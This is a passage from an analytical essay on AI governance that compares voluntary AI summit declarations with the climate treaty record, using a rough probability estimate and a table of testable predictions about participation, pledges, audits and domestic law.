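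Suppose, as a rough illustration, that someone starts with even odds that voluntary AI declarations will lead to binding international limits within ten years. She judges that a record like the climate one would be twice as likely if such declarations generally fail as if they generally succeed. Her estimate should then drop from 50% to 33%. If she thinks the differences between climate and AI weaken the evidence, so that the ratio is only 1.4, it should drop to 42%. The climate record can reasonably move a forecast by that much, but it doesn't justify confidence that AI declarations are bound to fail. The reviews covering hundreds of treaty studies deserve more weight than any single treaty.

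### Predictions and what would refute them

The climate record is still useful as a source of predictions, if each one comes with an observation that would count against it.

| Prediction from the climate record | What would refute it | AI record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wide participation goes with shallow content | Most countries, including the US and China, sign a text with a numerical limit on AI training or release | Supported, but by only a few summits |
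| Parties promise roughly what they already planned | Many adopt new practices because of a pledge | Partly contradicted: nine companies published their first safety frameworks after promising to at Seoul |
| Review changes pledges more than conduct | Companies under outside review hold back more models than similar companies without it | Untested |
| Parties drop costly promises when rivals are close | A company keeps such a promise while a rival overtakes it | Supported by Anthropic's dropped pause, with OpenAI's shelved release as evidence against |
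| Limits come from domestic law and market access before summit texts | Governments agree on a limit at a summit and then write it into law | Supported for safety frameworks, untested for fixed limits |
| Courts use summit texts only if they contain a usable standard | A court orders limits on AI on the strength of a general declaration | Untested |
| A crisis brings voluntary measures long before binding ones | A new binding limit on training or release by July 2027, in response to the Hugging Face attack | Supported so far |
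| Loss of trade or chips keeps members in better than reputation does | States stay in a demanding agreement that costs nothing to leave | Untested |

The United States refused to sign even the shallow Paris AI statement, which weakens the first prediction. Governments may care as much about a declaration's politics as about how much it would burden them.

The prediction about domestic law has the most evidence, from California and the EU. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with domestic rules, and argues that the United States is more likely to use a brief opening for international agreement if it already has working rules at home. But parliaments usually act faster than 90 governments can agree, so domestic law would probably come first even if the climate comparison were mistaken. Domestic law can also stall. *Resources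 for the Future* notes that many of the US climate policies that researchers recommend, including carbon prices, have never become federal law.

The White House accord should provide the first test of review, because the companies agreed to outside audits. The test would require public audit reports and comparable companies that did not sign. If the signatories rewrite their promises to match what they already do, the result will resemble the Singapore experiment, in which players kept their pledges by pledging very little.

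Nuclear arms control would be a better guide to AI than the COPs if the talks between Washington and Beijing led to a verified limit on AI training before either country had passed one at home. In the nuclear case, two rivals agreed on limits they could verify, without waiting for most other countries.
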